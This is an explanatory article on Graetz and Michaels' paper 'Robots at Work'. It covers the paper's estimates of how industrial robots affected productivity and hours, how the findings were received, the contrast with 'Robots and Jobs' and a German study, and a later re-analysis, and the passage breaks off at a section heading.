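# "Robots at Work" by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels: its reception and the contrast with "Robots and Jobs"

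## What "Robots at Work" found, and its first reception (2015 to 2018)

"Robots at Work" is an economics paper about the effects of industrial robots on productivity and employment in developed countries between 1993 and 2007. Georg Graetz, of Uppsala University, and Guy Michaels, of the London School of Economics, circulated it as a discussion paper in March 2015 and published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in December 2018. It was the first study to estimate these effects across countries. Its two best-known results are that robots raised productivity and that they had no statistically significant effect on total hours of work. The second result contrasts with "Robots and Jobs", a later paper in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used the same source of robot counts and found that robots lowered employment and wages in the United States.

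Before Graetz and Michaels (2015) wrote *Robots at Work*, economists had written a great deal about computers but almost nothing empirical about robots. Some authors expected robots and software to replace a large share of existing jobs. Others, including the economist Robert Gordon, had the opposite worry, that new technology was no longer raising productivity much. Graetz and Michaels examined whether robots had made the industries that adopted them more productive, and whether those industries had then used less labor.

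### Counting the robots

"Robots at Work" defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that moves in three or more axes, such as a welding arm in a car plant. The study excludes service robots, such as medical robots and drones.

The counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which collects delivery figures from nearly all robot suppliers, broken down by industry, country and year. Graetz and Michaels used these deliveries to estimate the stock of robots in use. They started from the IFR's estimate for 1993, added each year's deliveries, and wrote off ten percent of the stock a year for wear and obsolescence. Rates of five and fifteen percent gave similar results. For about half the countries, including the United States, the early figures weren't broken down by industry, so they divided the national total according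 to each industry's share in later years.

Robot density, the paper's central measure, is the stock of robots divided by millions of hours worked. The hours come from EUKLEMS, a database of industry accounts that also supplies value added (the value of output minus purchased inputs), wages, capital, prices, and hours split by workers' level of education. EUKLEMS and the robot data classify industries differently, and Graetz and Michaels could match 14 of the 28 EUKLEMS industries: nearly all of manufacturing, plus agriculture, mining, utilities, construction, and education and research. The sample covers these industries in 17 countries (the United States, fourteen in Europe, South Korea and Australia), which makes 238 country-industries, such as German car making or Spanish textiles. It leaves out two of the largest users of robots, China because it is not in EUKLEMS, and Japan because its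 robot counts jump when the definition of a robot changes.

Average density rose from 0.58 robots per million hours worked in 1993 to 1.48 in 2007. Germany had the highest density in 1993 and added the most, 2.7 per million hours, compared with about 1.0 in the United States. Industries differed even more, with makers of transport equipment adding 8.1 and construction firms 0.02. Falling prices are the obvious explanation for the increase. In the six countries with price data, list prices roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 percent.

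### From counts to causes

The basic comparison is simple. For each country-industry, Graetz and Michaels took the change in the logarithm of an outcome from 1993 to 2007 and related it to the change in robot use over the same years:

$\Delta Y_{ci} = \gamma_1 + \gamma_2\,\Delta robots_{ci} + \gamma_3\,controls_{ci} + \varepsilon_{ci}$

Here *c* is the country, *i* is the industry, and $\gamma_2$ is the number of interest. They used one long change instead of fourteen annual ones because they cared about long-run trends and yearly figures are noisier. Stopping in 2007 excluded the Great Recession. In most versions they also gave each country its own trend, so that the regression compares German car making with German textiles rather than Greek textiles.

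$\Delta robots$ is awkward to use directly because most country-industries added almost no robots. The median increase was about 0.02 robots per million hours, while the largest was 28, so a straight line fitted to the raw increases depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Graetz and Michaels therefore ranked the increases and used each country-industry's percentile, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. This improved the fit considerably, but the estimates describe a move up the ranking, not the effect of an additional robot. A later re-analysis emphasized the choice to use percentiles.

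Even a good fit does not establish the direction of causation. Industries may buy more robots because they are growing quickly, and suppliers may design robots for fast-growing industries. The robot counts also contain measurement error, which tends to bias estimates toward zero. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts robot use but is assumed to affect the outcome only through robots.

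They built their main instrument, replaceable hours, from job titles. The IFR publishes a list of what robots do, such as welding, assembling and processing. If an occupation's name in the 2000 US census contained one of these applications, Graetz and Michaels marked the occupation as replaceable. They then used the 1980 census, from before robots were common, to work out what share of each industry's hours belonged to such occupations. Industries with a high share in 1980 did add robots faster once prices fell, and the statistical link is strong. In the final version, *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) added a second instrument based on the same principle. It measures how much an industry's work involved reaching and handling, which robot arms do comparatively well, relative to other physical tasks.

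The key assumption may not hold, because an industry with many welders and assemblers in 1980 may differ from others in many ways besides its suitability for robots. To check, Graetz and Michaels looked at 72 country-industries that had no robots in 1993 and found that replaceable hours did not predict their productivity growth between 1979 and 1993. The coefficient was −0.13, compared with 1.15 for the full sample after 1993. This is reassuring, but the standard error of 0.56 means that the check could have missed a fairly large earlier trend. The instrument also has only one value per industry across all 17 countries, so it cannot separate the effect of robots from anything else that happened to that industry everywhere.

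### Productivity, prices and wages

In the plain regressions, moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top goes with 0.36 log points more labor productivity (value added per hour) without country trends and 0.57 with them. That is 43 to 77 percent more over fourteen years, or 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The gains were concentrated in the top quarter of the ranking. That quarter added on average more than ten times as many robots per hour worked as the quarter below it, so Graetz and Michaels concluded that each additional robot brought a smaller gain than the one before.

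The table gives the estimates that include country trends, with standard errors in parentheses. The figures for output prices come from slides that Graetz and Michaels prepared for a conference in October 2015; the others are from the March paper. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not account for.

| Change from bottom to top of the ranking, in log points | Plain regression | With replaceable hours as instrument |
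|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 0.57 (0.12) | 0.87 (0.16) |
| Value added | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.61 (0.14) |
| Total factor productivity | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Output prices | −0.35 (0.11) | −0.54 (0.12) |
| Average wage | 0.045 (0.012) | 0.070 (0.016) |
| Hours worked | 0.03 (0.10) | −0.27 (0.16) |

Wages rose far less than productivity. Much more of the gain seems to have gone to customers, through lower prices, than to workers. The estimated effects on labor's share of income were negative but too imprecise to show whether robots reduced it.

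The number that traveled furthest is the contribution to growth, and it takes a few more steps. Graetz and Michaels asked what productivity would have been in 2007 if robot densities had stayed at their 1993 levels. For this they used a deliberately low estimate, 0.35, from a regression that also gives each industry its own trend. On that basis the robot-using industries would have been about 16 percent less productive. Those industries made up around a third of the economy or less, and if robots did nothing anywhere else, the loss for the economy as a whole comes to about 5 percent. Spread over fourteen years, that is 0.36 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, out of an average of 2 percent. The same calculation gives 0.37 points for GDP growth. (The published abstract exists online in two versions, one with 0.36 for labor productivity and one with 0.37. Nothing hangs on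 the difference.)

For comparison, they cite an estimate that steam power added about 0.35 points a year to British labor productivity growth between 1850 and 1910, a period about four times as long as the one they study. Estimates for information technology from 1995 to 2005 are higher, at 0.6 points in the European Union and 1.0 in the United States. Robots were only about 2 percent of the capital in the industries that used them, yet the paper credits them with about a sixth of productivity growth. Readers who find that hard to believe have some reason to look again at the ranking and at what else was happening in the industries near the top.

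### Hours of work

Economic theory gives no firm prediction about whether robots raise or lower hours worked, and Graetz and Michaels use a small model to show why. When robots get cheaper, firms use them in place of workers, and σ is the strength of this response. Costs and prices then fall, so customers buy more of the product, and ε is the strength of that response. Hours in the robot-using industry rise if ε is larger than σ and fall if it is smaller. The result can depend on which industries are compared. Between construction and car making, ε is low because buyers will not readily swap a house for a car when cars get cheaper. Between two countries' car industries, it may be high because buyers will swap an American car for a German one.

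The data also left the effect on hours uncertain. In the plain regression, the estimated effect is close to zero. With replaceable hours as the instrument, the estimate is −0.27, or about 23 percent fewer hours at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. This estimate is not significant at the conventional five percent level, which is why the abstract reports no significant effect. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 percent fewer hours to 4 percent more, so the result does not show that robots had no effect. Graetz and Michaels describe some of the estimates as "negative and close to significant".

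In some versions the estimates are statistically significant. When Graetz and Michaels allowed for errors that are correlated within a country, the same −0.27 had a standard error of 0.12, making it narrowly significant at the five percent level. The October slides show −0.28 with a standard error of 0.13, again a little over twice the standard error, under a headline that still reports no significant aggregate effect.

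The estimate turns slightly positive, at 0.06, when an industry's robot density in 1993 is the instrument. The choice of industries matters even more. The effect on hours is negative and significant without agriculture, but strongly positive, at 0.62, without the industries whose products are not traded. The industry averages point to a likely reason. Agriculture used almost no robots but lost a great many hours, so including it makes the effect of robots look more positive. Construction and education also used almost no robots, but their hours grew, which pulls the estimate down. In the plain regressions, giving each industry its own trend removes much of this difference and brings the estimate back to roughly zero. The safest reading is that these data cannot distinguish a moderate loss of hours from no loss.

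"Total hours" means the hours of all workers in a country-industry, regardless of skill, and the regressions compare country-industries that added many robots with those that added few. If workers who lost factory jobs found none in shops or hospitals, or if cheaper cars left families with more to spend in restaurants, neither effect would appear in the comparison. The finding is therefore weaker than a claim about national employment, although people have often read it as one.

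Graetz and Michaels changed their wording on who lost work between the two versions. In the March 2015 abstract, they report "some evidence" that robots reduced the hours of both low-skilled and middle-skilled workers. (Low-skilled in most countries means without a high school diploma; middle-skilled means high school graduates and people with some college.) In the 2018 abstract, they leave out the middle group and write that robots "did reduce low-skilled workers' employment share".

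The tables from 2015 suggest why the middle group dropped out. The instrumented estimate for middle-skilled hours was −0.26 in March, with a standard error of 0.12, but only −0.04 in October, with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate for low-skilled hours shrank from −0.43 to −0.21 but remained clearly negative. The later wording is firmer about low-skilled workers, but it refers to their share of employment, which can fall while their hours hold steady if other groups work more. The 2018 abstract therefore doesn't go as far as saying that robots destroyed low-skilled jobs. Anyone who cites the paper for harm to middle-skilled workers is relying on a draft.

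### First readers

Graetz and Michaels were the first to popularize their paper, in a 2015 column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research. They wrote that fears of robots destroying jobs on a large scale "have not materialized", and in the same sentence repeated the caveat about low- and middle-skilled workers. They left out the remark that some estimates for hours came close to significance. They also made the historical comparisons more favorable to robots. The column puts robots roughly on a par with American highways, whereas the paper credits postwar road building with a full percentage point of growth a year. The World Economic Forum republished the column as *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*

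The economist Brad DeLong recommended the paper on April 27, 2015, in Equitable Growth's *Today's Must-Must-Read*. The post consists of the abstract, including the sentence about less-skilled workers. Other coverage focused more on growth. Brookings' early notice, *Robots are infiltrating the growth statistics*, opened with the 0.36 and 0.37 points and welcomed the paper as evidence in a debate that had relied on anecdote. Robohub, a robotics site, presented the comparison with steam as a statement about the US economy, though the steam figure was for Britain and the robot figure was an average over 17 countries.

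*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a White House report on AI (Executive Office of the President, December 2016), cites "Robots at Work" twice in its opening pages, both times for growth. The introduction gives the estimated contribution of robots to GDP growth, rounded to 0.4 percentage points, as an example of what automation had already done for the economy, and suggests that AI "may not be so different". The next sentence adds that some US manufacturers produced more with fewer workers "at some facilities", which cannot have come from Graetz and Michaels because they had no data on individual factories. The second citation gives the 0.36 percentage points of labor productivity growth, just before a passage on how far productivity growth had slowed in the United States.

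Neither citation mentions hours or low-skilled workers. A few pages later, when the Executive Office of the President discussed the near-term effect of AI on jobs, it used two forecasts instead. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated 9 percent.

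## Job losses in the United States, none overall in Germany (2017 to 2021)

Frey and Osborne estimated that machines might become able to do 47 percent of jobs. Their estimate doesn't account for whether firms will find the machines worth buying, or whether other employers will hire the people who lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) made both objections in *Robots and Jobs* and set out to measure how robots had already affected employment and wages in American local labor markets, using the same IFR data as Graetz and Michaels. Their published article of the same name (2020) kept the basic design and revised the model behind it.

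### Predicting where the robots went

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, some of which robots can perform. When robots become able to weld, firms use them in place of welders, which reduces demand for labor (the displacement effect). Welding also becomes cheaper, which raises output and creates work in the remaining tasks and in other industries (the productivity effect). The net effect on demand for labor depends largely on how much money the robot saves. A robot that costs nearly as much as a welder replaces the welder without making cars much cheaper, so it creates little work elsewhere.

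To estimate the balance, they compared 722 commuting zones, groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted robots by commuting zone, so they predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its industries:

$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\, APR_i$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is the share of zone *c*'s workers who were in industry *i* in 1970, before robots were common. $APR_i$, the adjusted penetration of robots, is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, minus an allowance for the growth of its output. If car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers, a zone with a tenth of its workers in car making gets 2 points of exposure from that industry. Actual exposure was below 0.7 in many parts of the country and between 5 and 10 in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas.

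American robot purchases are a poor basis for this calculation. Car makers might buy robots because their unions have pushed up wages, or delay buying them because Detroit is in recession, and either event could change employment directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore took $APR_i$ from five countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics: Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might have little relevance to American factories. If an industry adopts robots in all five countries, the reason is more likely to be better robots than conditions specific to the United States. They used the European measure as the instrumental variable for American exposure.

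This approach would still give the wrong answer if something else, such as import competition, hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe. The checks are fairly reassuring, since controlling for Chinese imports and routine jobs hardly changes the result, and zones with high later exposure were not already falling behind. The coefficient on the employment rate is 0.006 for 1970 to 1990, with a standard error of 0.070, compared with −0.45 after 1990. This test is much more precise than the one in "Robots at Work".

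A bigger worry is that car making accounts for 67 percent of the variation in exposure across zones, so anything else that hurt car towns could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the two, they found a coefficient of −0.46 for robots in car making and −0.37 for robots in other industries, and could not reject that the coefficients were equal.

### From a local loss to a national one

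In their main estimates, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate (the share of the population with a private-sector job) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The employment estimate works out at about six jobs lost per robot, with much of the loss outside the factories. In a breakdown of the −0.45 estimate, manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points. Most of the rest was in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, which lost local customers.

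These are differences between places, and they don't add up to a national total. People in a zone without robots still buy the cheaper goods, and some of them own shares in the firms that make them. To allow for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo added trade between zones to their model and made several assumptions:

- Goods move between zones at no cost, and buyers switch fairly readily between the same good from different zones (an elasticity of 5).
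- Households across the country share the extra profits.
- A robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over, and cuts costs by about 30 percent.

They then calculated how strongly the supply of labor and of robots must respond for the model to match the local estimates. With those values, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The fall in employment equals about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

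Acemoglu and Restrepo's result changed little when they varied the main parameters, but it changed between versions of the paper. In 2017, they estimated a local employment loss of 0.37 percentage points and a preferred national loss of 0.34. The national figure fell to 0.18 if they counted only losses in the industries most exposed to robots. By 2020, the local estimate was slightly larger and the preferred national estimate was about two-fifths smaller. The local estimate comes fairly directly from data, while the national one depends heavily on the model, and they ask for more caution with it.

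"Robots and Jobs" calls "Robots at Work" "pioneering" and does not claim to refute it. It reports that its own industry data confirm the earlier finding on productivity, and that replaceable hours correlate closely with its European measure of robot adoption. It claims to add a more credible source of variation, and estimates of the effects on whole local economies instead of single industries. Its summary of the earlier results mentions higher productivity, higher wages and less work for the low-skilled, but omits the finding on total hours, the one that seems to conflict with its own.

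### The same design in Germany

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied this design to 402 German counties and cities between 1994 and 2014. An earlier version of the study, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), put German use at 7.6 robots per thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in the United States. Manufacturing also employed about 25 percent of German workers, against less than 9 percent of American ones. If robots simply destroyed jobs, Germany should therefore have lost more of them than the United States.

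Dauth and colleagues found almost no effect on total employment. For each additional predicted robot per thousand workers, employment growth over the twenty years changed as follows:

| Sector | Effect on employment growth, in percentage points | Conventional standard error | Shift-share standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
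| Total | +0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Each robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing. The effect on average wages was also close to zero.

The last column makes it less certain that manufacturing lost jobs and other sectors replaced them. Two car towns are both affected by whatever happens to the car industry, so the 402 areas are not independent observations. Shift-share standard errors allow for this, and with them neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is significant at the five percent level. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried a similar correction, which made no systematic difference to their standard errors. The contrast with the United States is more certain. Even with the larger of the two standard errors for the employment rate, the German estimate ranges from about four jobs lost per robot to nearly five gained, which excludes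 the American figure of six lost.

The German estimate of zero also comes from comparing areas. Employment did no worse in areas with many robots than in areas with few, but robots could still have raised or lowered employment in the country as a whole.

Nearly all the new jobs outside manufacturing were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security work for other firms. That fits the productivity effect, because a factory that produces more needs more of these services. Outsourcing could also explain it. If a car maker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners' jobs count as service jobs instead of manufacturing jobs, even if the work is unchanged. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may have coincided with such outsourcing, which would exaggerate both the loss in manufacturing and the gain in services without affecting total employment.

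More robots made people already in manufacturing more likely to still be at their original plant in 2014, often in a different occupation, and less likely to be at another manufacturing plant. The two effects largely cancel. People who entered the labor market after 1994 account for just over half of the manufacturing loss (0.25 of the 0.47 points). Most of them started in services because factory jobs had never opened for them, not because they had lost one. In areas with more robots, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose faster, and the share with an apprenticeship grew more slowly or fell.

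Manufacturing job losses were larger in areas with below-median union membership (a coefficient of −0.75) than in the others (−0.26). The claim that German institutions limited job losses usually rests on this difference, but the evidence is weak. The shift-share standard errors are 0.54 and 0.28, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Dauth and colleagues also warn that the two groups of areas may differ in other ways.

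### Why the answers differ

The three studies share a source of robot data and little else.

| | Graetz and Michaels | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Dauth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | 238 country-industries | 722 commuting zones | 402 counties and cities |
| Main employment outcome | Hours worked in the industry | Share of residents with a private-sector job | Number of jobs in the area |
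| Source of variation | Replaceable hours in each industry | Local industry mix and robot adoption in five European countries | Local industry mix and robot adoption in seven European countries |
| Countries and years | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
| Effect on total employment | Not significant | Negative | Not significant |

The difference between comparing industries and comparing towns cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the German study applied the American design to another country and got a different result. The difference in years doesn't explain it either. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their period to 2014, the local effect shrank to a loss of 0.25 points but remained clearly negative. When Dauth and colleagues ended theirs in 2007, they still found no loss in total employment.

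Comparisons between industries can also show job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 19 industries within the United States and found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 0.75 percent lower employment in the industry (standard error 0.35), while value added grew faster. American industries that adopted robots therefore produced more with fewer people, so the relationship between robots and employment differs by country at the industry level too.

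Even so, the same events can produce very different numbers depending on what one compares. Suppose a country consists of two towns, A and B, with 1,000 jobs each, and 400 of A's jobs are in a car plant. Robots replace 30 workers at the plant. Those workers spend less, so A also loses 20 jobs in shops and restaurants. Cars get cheaper, so people in B have more to spend, and B gains 20 jobs.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
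|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
| Town B | 1,000 | 1,020 | +2% |
| Car plant | 400 | 370 | −7.5% |
| All other employers | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0% |
| Whole country | 2,000 | 1,970 | −1.5% |

An economist who compares towns finds a gap of 7 points, and one who compares industries finds a gap of 7.5, but the country has lost 1.5 percent of its jobs. The gap between towns is too large because it adds B's gain to A's loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed their trade model to solve this problem. The gap between industries leaves out the changes in shop jobs because the 20 lost in A and the 20 gained in B cancel out.

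Changing one number makes the country more like Germany. Instead of losing 20 service jobs, A gains 30, because the busier plant hires local contractors. A ends with 1,000 jobs and the country with 2,020. The gap between industries has widened to more than 10 points, although there are now more jobs than at the start.

Comparisons across countries can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the plant in A competes with a foreign plant that also has 400 workers but buys no robots. A's cars become cheaper and take sales from the rival. The plant in A hires 30 people to meet the extra demand, which brings it back to 400, while the rival cuts 40 jobs. The two plants together now employ 40 fewer people, but a comparison between them would suggest that robots protect jobs, because employment is unchanged at the plant with robots and down 10 percent at the plant without them.

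In the 2015 model by Graetz and Michaels, this is the case where customers respond more strongly than firms (ε larger than σ), because buyers switch readily between two countries' cars. The estimates in "Robots at Work" mix comparisons between countries, like this one, with comparisons between industries. The estimated effect on hours is negative when the instrument is replaceable hours, which differs only between industries. It is about zero when the regression includes separate trends for each industry and so mostly compares the same industry in different countries. We would expect this pattern if robot users took sales from foreign competitors, but it is only suggestive, because the plain regression without industry trends also gives an estimate near zero.

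Germany and the United States differ mostly in what happened outside manufacturing. If manufacturing's share of the American losses is the same as in the breakdown above, about two of the six jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing and four were elsewhere. In Germany, 1.7 manufacturing jobs were lost per robot and 2.0 jobs were gained elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues describe German displacement as about half the American, but even then most of the gap lies outside manufacturing. Strong unions may explain why German plants kept their workers, but they do not obviously explain why business services grew.

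Exports are a more promising explanation. The German gains outside manufacturing came almost entirely from areas exposed to robots in car making, and Germany sells a large share of its cars abroad. A plant that sells worldwide can expand much further when its costs fall, and it then buys more from local firms. Germany also builds many of the robots, which creates jobs directly. Some of the German gain may therefore have come at the expense of workers in other countries. But there is little sign that German exports explain the American losses, since Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar estimates after controlling for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea.

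## A re-analysis, the limits of the robot data, and later studies (2021 to 2026)

All three studies use the IFR data, so a flaw in those counts could distort any of them. The IFR is a trade association that collects the figures mainly to inform robot makers about their markets. Academic research has always been a secondary purpose, according to Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, an independent assessment of the database. They also consider the database the only reliable source that covers many countries over a long period, which is why so much of this research depends on it.

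### What the robot counts leave out

The IFR data record the number of robots, not their value. A heavy welding arm and a small packing arm each add one to the total, and a robot from 2019 counts the same as one from 1993. Robots have improved a great deal, so the counts understate how much robotic capacity has grown. Graetz and Michaels listed this limitation in their 2015 slides. Price data would only partly solve the problem, because the robot itself makes up about a third of the cost of a working system, and computers, software and other equipment make up the rest. The counts also leave out single-purpose equipment such as conveyors and weaving machines, and robots that companies build for their own use, so an industry can automate heavily and have few robots in the data.

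Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average across countries and the years 1993 to 2019, 45 percent of the robot stock was not assigned to an industry, either because suppliers had not specified one or because the IFR could not disclose it. In Western and Northern Europe the share was 28 percent. The unclassified share fell sharply after 2005, so the problem is worst in the years that matter most for "Robots at Work". Only eight countries (Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Norway) have industry figures for the whole period. Graetz and Michaels filled the gaps using each industry's share of robots in later years, which assigns too many robots to industries that adopted them late and too few to those that adopted them early.

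According to Müller (2025), in the IFR's statistical yearbook, *World Robotics 2025*, the American figures up to 2010 cover all of North America, so they include robots in Canada and Mexico. Before 2004 they covered only sales by members of the North American trade association, so part of any increase across that year may reflect better coverage instead of more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid some of these problems by using European counts to predict where robots went, but their estimate of six jobs lost per robot still depends on an American count.

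Japan's figures before 2001 included single-purpose machines, which other countries leave out. Those machines stay in the Japanese stock until they wear out, so starting the analysis in 2001 would not have made Japan comparable.

The assumption about how long robots last is a smaller problem. The IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years, although a pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 might be more accurate. A depreciation rate of five percent a year comes closest to matching the IFR's own totals, and using that rate made little difference to the results in "Robots at Work".

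### Ranking industries that have almost no robots

Errors in the robot counts have little effect on the top of the ranking that Graetz and Michaels used, because makers of transport equipment would be near the top under any reasonable count. Lower down, the ranking depends on very small numbers of robots. Three economists in Vienna, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, took this as the starting point for their re-analysis, *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry Level Data* (2021). They used the original code, which they praised Graetz and Michaels for sharing. Their *Replication Package for "Robots at Work?"* (2024) reruns that code with only minor changes before adding new variables.

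In the first version of the re-analysis, from February 2021, Bekhtiar and colleagues compared three points in the ranking. A country-industry at the median had added 0.087 more robots per million hours than one at the 5th percentile, and one at the 95th percentile had added 7.823 more than the median. Each gap spans 45 percentiles, so they count equally in the regression, although the second is 90 times as large as the first. In an industry with 600,000 workers, who together work about a billion hours a year, the smaller gap comes to 87 robots.

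The ranking distorts comparisons between whole industries in the same way. Education and research added 0.06 robots per million hours and had an average rank of 0.44. Transport equipment added 8.07, more than 130 times as many, but its average rank was only about twice as high, at 0.87. The results of a regression that uses the ranking therefore depend a good deal on differences between industries where robots can hardly have mattered.

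The ranking is still useful because replaceable hours predicts it much more strongly than it predicts the raw increase in robots. Economists measure that strength with an F-statistic and usually want it to be at least 10. In the re-analysis, it is only about 4 for the raw increase, compared with 34 for the ranking. Bekhtiar and colleagues accept that the ranking removes a lot of noise, and object more to the industries that Graetz and Michaels ranked.

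### The robotizing industries alone

Manufacturing and mining added 1.8 robots per million hours on average, and the other industries added 0.03. The two groups also differ in ways that have nothing to do with robots. Manufacturers and mines face worldwide price competition, while governments regulate utilities and subsidize farms, and schools serve mainly their own country. Normally one would deal with this by giving each industry its own trend. That is impossible with replaceable hours, which has a single value per industry, because the trends would absorb all of its variation. Bekhtiar and colleagues instead dropped agriculture, utilities, construction, and education and research, and compared the remaining ten industries with each other. (The dividing line is not perfect. Paper makers stay in the sample as manufacturers, though they added fewer robots per hour than mines did. Leaving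 out mining as well does not change the main conclusions.)

Like Graetz and Michaels in their fuller regressions, they also controlled for country trends, initial wages, the amount and growth of capital per worker, and the share of capital in information technology. They added controls for import competition and the ages of the workforce. Age matters because robots mostly replace middle-aged workers. When these workers become scarce, their wages rise and robots become a better investment. An aging workforce may also affect productivity directly.

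The table shows the estimates from the December 2021 version with all of these controls and replaceable hours as the instrument. The wage estimates also control for changes in workers' education and in the share of women, as does the wage part of the original comparison for education. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an asterisk marks significance at the five percent level.

| Change from bottom to top of the ranking | All 14 industries | Robotizing industries only |
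|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, log points | 1.207 (0.312)* | 0.614 (0.294)* |
| Total factor productivity, log points | 0.905 (0.217)* | 0.716 (0.230)* |
| Output prices, log points | −0.879 (0.289)* | −0.496 (0.298) |
| Hours worked, log points | −0.682 (0.317)* | 0.617 (0.356) |
| Average wage, log points | 0.049 (0.037) | −0.054 (0.011)* |
| Low-skilled share of hours, percentage points | −13.7 (4.9)* | −0.5 (0.6) |

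The productivity gain remains but is about half as large. It depends on the age controls, since without them the estimate for robotizing industries is 0.52 and not significant. The estimate also falls when the ranking is replaced with the raw increase in robots (from 0.151 to 0.085) or a logarithmic measure (from 0.99 to 0.68), so the ranking does not explain the drop.

"Half" refers to the regression coefficient, and the contribution to growth falls by less. Using the same cautious method as Graetz and Michaels, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculate that productivity in the whole economy would have been 3.5 percent lower in 2007 without the increase in robots, compared with 5.1 percent in the original paper. That is about 0.25 percentage points of growth a year instead of 0.36. The coefficient behind the new figure is slightly higher than the original one (0.37 against 0.35), so the reduction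 seems to come from no longer crediting robots with gains in industries that had hardly any robots. With the same method, the instrumented estimate of 0.614 would give 4.4 percent, and the estimate of 1.207 would give 13.5 percent, which they reasonably consider too high to believe.

The original effect on hours was not significant, so its reversal doesn't overturn a finding. In the re-analysis, the estimate for all 14 industries is also not significant until the age controls are added. The estimate is negative because hours fell by about 16 percent in manufacturing and mining and rose by about 2 percent in the other industries. Any comparison between the two groups therefore makes robots look harmful, whatever caused the decline of factory work.

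The positive estimate doesn't show that robots created jobs either. Hours may just have fallen less in the industries that added more robots. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 percent fewer hours at the top of the ranking to nearly four times as many. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the one for productivity. Value added is productivity multiplied by hours, so the two coefficients add up to 1.23, which would mean that robots more than tripled an industry's value added in fourteen years. More likely, some other factor helped the same industries. When Bekhtiar and colleagues hold output and prices constant, the estimate for hours drops to 0.055. But higher output is one way robots can affect employment, so this regression can't measure the full effect of robots.

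The wage estimate depends on both the choice of industries and the controls. With controls close to those of Graetz and Michaels, the estimate for all 14 industries is 0.084 and significant, but it loses significance with the age and gender controls. Among robotizing industries, the estimate is always negative but is significant only with the age and gender controls. In that case, wages are about 5 percent lower at the top of the ranking than at the bottom, which fits the American findings better than the original result did.

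The last row of the table concerns the only labor market loss in the 2018 abstract, the falling share of low-skilled workers. Within the robotizing industries, this decline nearly disappears. Simple regressions suggest that the share of middle-skilled workers fell instead, by 1.6 percentage points, but the instrumented estimate is only 0.4 points and not significant. The evidence in "Robots at Work" for harm to low-skilled workers therefore depends on comparing factories with industries such as farming and education.

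The price result weakens the idea that customers received most of the gains, though the estimate of −0.5 is not close to zero. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite research by Joel Stiebale, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner that links robots with higher markups, which would mean firms kept part of the savings.

The smaller sample is the main reason for caution. Four countries (Denmark, France, Ireland and Sweden) drop out because they lack data on workers' ages. This matters little for productivity, since the estimates are similar when the same twelve countries are used throughout. But the robotizing sample has 120 observations and only ten values of the instrument, one for each industry. Standard errors are often too small when there are so few independent groups. Even if they are correct, the two productivity estimates are too imprecise to say confidently that the true effect is half as large.

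### An instrument that changes sign

Bekhtiar and colleagues found that reaching and handling, the second instrument in the 2018 article, fails within manufacturing. An instrumented estimate divides the instrument's relationship with the outcome by its relationship with robot use. Across all industries, those with more reaching and handling in 1980 later used more robots (a coefficient of 2.1), but within manufacturing they used fewer (−4.5), even though robots do these tasks well. Manufacturing industries with more reaching and handling also had faster productivity growth (4.4). Dividing 4.4 by −4.5 gives about −1, which would imply that robots made factories less productive.

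An instrument is supposed to push robot use in the same direction wherever it has an effect, a condition called monotonicity. The positive relationship across all industries seems to arise because factories have both more robots and more reaching and handling than farms or schools do. The negative relationship within manufacturing is also uncertain, since it is based on only nine industries and becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero when mining is added. So the instrument is probably a poor guide to which factories adopt robots, and the agreement between the two instruments supports the original results less than it appeared to. Replaceable hours does better, since its relationship with robot use stays positive and gets steeper in the smaller sample. Other researchers have used Graetz and Michaels's instruments to study routine jobs and the gender pay gap, so the warning applies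 to those studies too.

### From "collapse" to "halving"

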